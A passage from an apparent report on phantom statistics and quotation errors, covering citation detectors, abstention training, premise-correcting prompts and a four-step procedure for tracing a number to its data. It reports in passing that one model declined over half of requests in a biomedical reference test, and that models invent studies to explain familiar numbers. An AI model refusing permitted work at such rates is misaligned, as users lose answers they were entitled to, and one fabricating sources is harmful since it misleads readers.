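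A detector also needs access to the source. For papers behind a paywall, *BibAgent* (2026) proposes reconstructing the content from how other papers cite them, and giving no verdict if that evidence is sparse or inconsistent. This is risky because scholars copy one another's mistakes. Nearly everyone who cited the commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale misquoted it, so this method would have confirmed the error.

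### Questioning premises and declining to answer

Checking a claim against its source does not catch an error that the source also contains. Asking chatbots to correct unsupported assumptions cut their errors on brain myths embedded in prompts by more than half, but this works only if users think to ask. Developers could add the instruction to every conversation. They would first need to measure how often it makes a model dispute true statements, which would annoy users and could mislead them.

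Developers can also train models to say when they don't have an answer, and change tests so that they no longer reward guessing. These changes should do more to stop a model from inventing a study to explain a familiar number than to stop it from repeating the number. The drawback is that users get fewer answers. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, declined more than half of the requests in the biomedical reference test.

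*MuninAI* tests whether a system abstains when the relevant documents are missing from its collection. Models could be asked in a similar test for the original source of a phantom statistic. The correct answer would be that nobody has found one, and a model could lose points for naming the organisation that most web pages credit.

### Tracing a number to its data

Anyone with access to the sources can trace a statistic in four steps:

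1. Open the cited page and find the number. Note exactly what it measures, in whom or what, and in which year.
2. Check whether the page reports its own data or credits another source. If it credits another source, open that one and repeat the comparison.
3. Stop at the document that explains how its authors collected or calculated the data, and compare its wording with the original claim.
4. If a source is missing, does not contain the number or leads back to an earlier page, report "original not found". Give the last document reached and the date of the search.

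Recording where the search ended saves the next person from repeating it.

For example, Sarol and colleagues write in the introduction to their study that 25.4% of medical articles contained a quotation error. They cite the 2015 meta-analysis by Jergas and Baethge, where 25.4% is the share of quotations that were wrong, not the share of articles with an error.

A reader who traces the number further back will reach 28 audits, for which the two researchers later corrected the error rate to 17.0%. If errors occurred at random at that rate, about 98% of articles with 20 quotations would contain at least one error.

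The data behind the 25.4% therefore exist, but the claim about articles is a phantom statistic because the cited paper contains no such finding. Searching the paper for "25.4%" would have seemed to confirm the claim. The procedure catches the error only because its first step is to record what the number is supposed to measure.

Other chains end without data, as those for the two irrigation statistics did. The honest way to report such numbers is to write "original not found" and name the last document in the chain.

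No published system seems to carry out all four steps. CiteGuard can find a paper that contains a claim, but it does not check whether the claim originated there. Huang and colleagues describe a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2021 for detecting secondary quotation. It looks for papers that cite both an original work and a second paper that cites the same work. If the two papers describe the original in nearly the same words, with a similarity above 0.9, the method flags a possible secondary quotation.

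This would miss a writer who cites only the second source, as Seth Goldenberg did when he cited Time for the attention-span figure. The method also depends on formal citations, which most news stories and web pages lack. The detector by Sarol and colleagues cannot catch the cases this method misses, because they combined secondary quotations with accurate ones when they trained it.

A language model with web search could follow links to trace a statistic to its source and draft a record of each step. A person would still need to confirm that the last document is the original source, since the model might stop at a page that only sounds authoritative. A fair test would mix phantom statistics with sound ones and count both how often the system names a false source and how often it gives up when a real one exists.

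### Who does the work

Organisations already use some of these remedies, but most of the measured effects come from controlled tests.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup while writing | Controlled test on 931 papers | Authors and the makers of their software |
| Screening of manuscripts | In use at publishers, with no controlled measure of its effect | Editors, and authors who have to answer false alarms |
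| arXiv's suspensions | In use since May 2026, effect unknown | Staff and volunteer moderators |
| Links to exact passages | Tests of answers to questions | Developers, and readers who open the links |
| Detectors of quotation errors | Tests on human papers, with many errors missed | Reviewers and editors who check the flags |
| Requests to correct premises | Test of three chatbots on 20 myths | Users, unless developers make it the default |
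| Training to abstain | Tests of factual recall and references | Developers, while users get fewer answers |
| Tracing by hand | Successful in individual cases | Researchers, librarians and journalists |

Flagged quotations would take reviewers the most time. An article with 45 references would have about 70 quotations, at an average of 1.56 per reference. A detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 15 of them, six wrongly. Checking those 15 would take a reviewer almost four hours, assuming 15 minutes each, and the detector would miss two or three errors.

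Journals could move some of the work of checking citations to authors by asking them to quote the supporting passage for each one. At a minute per passage, an author with 70 citations would need a little over an hour with the sources open, and much longer without having read them. Reviewers could then check a few passages at random. Nobody seems to have tested this rule. An author could ask a model to find the passages, but a program could at least confirm that the quoted words were in the source.
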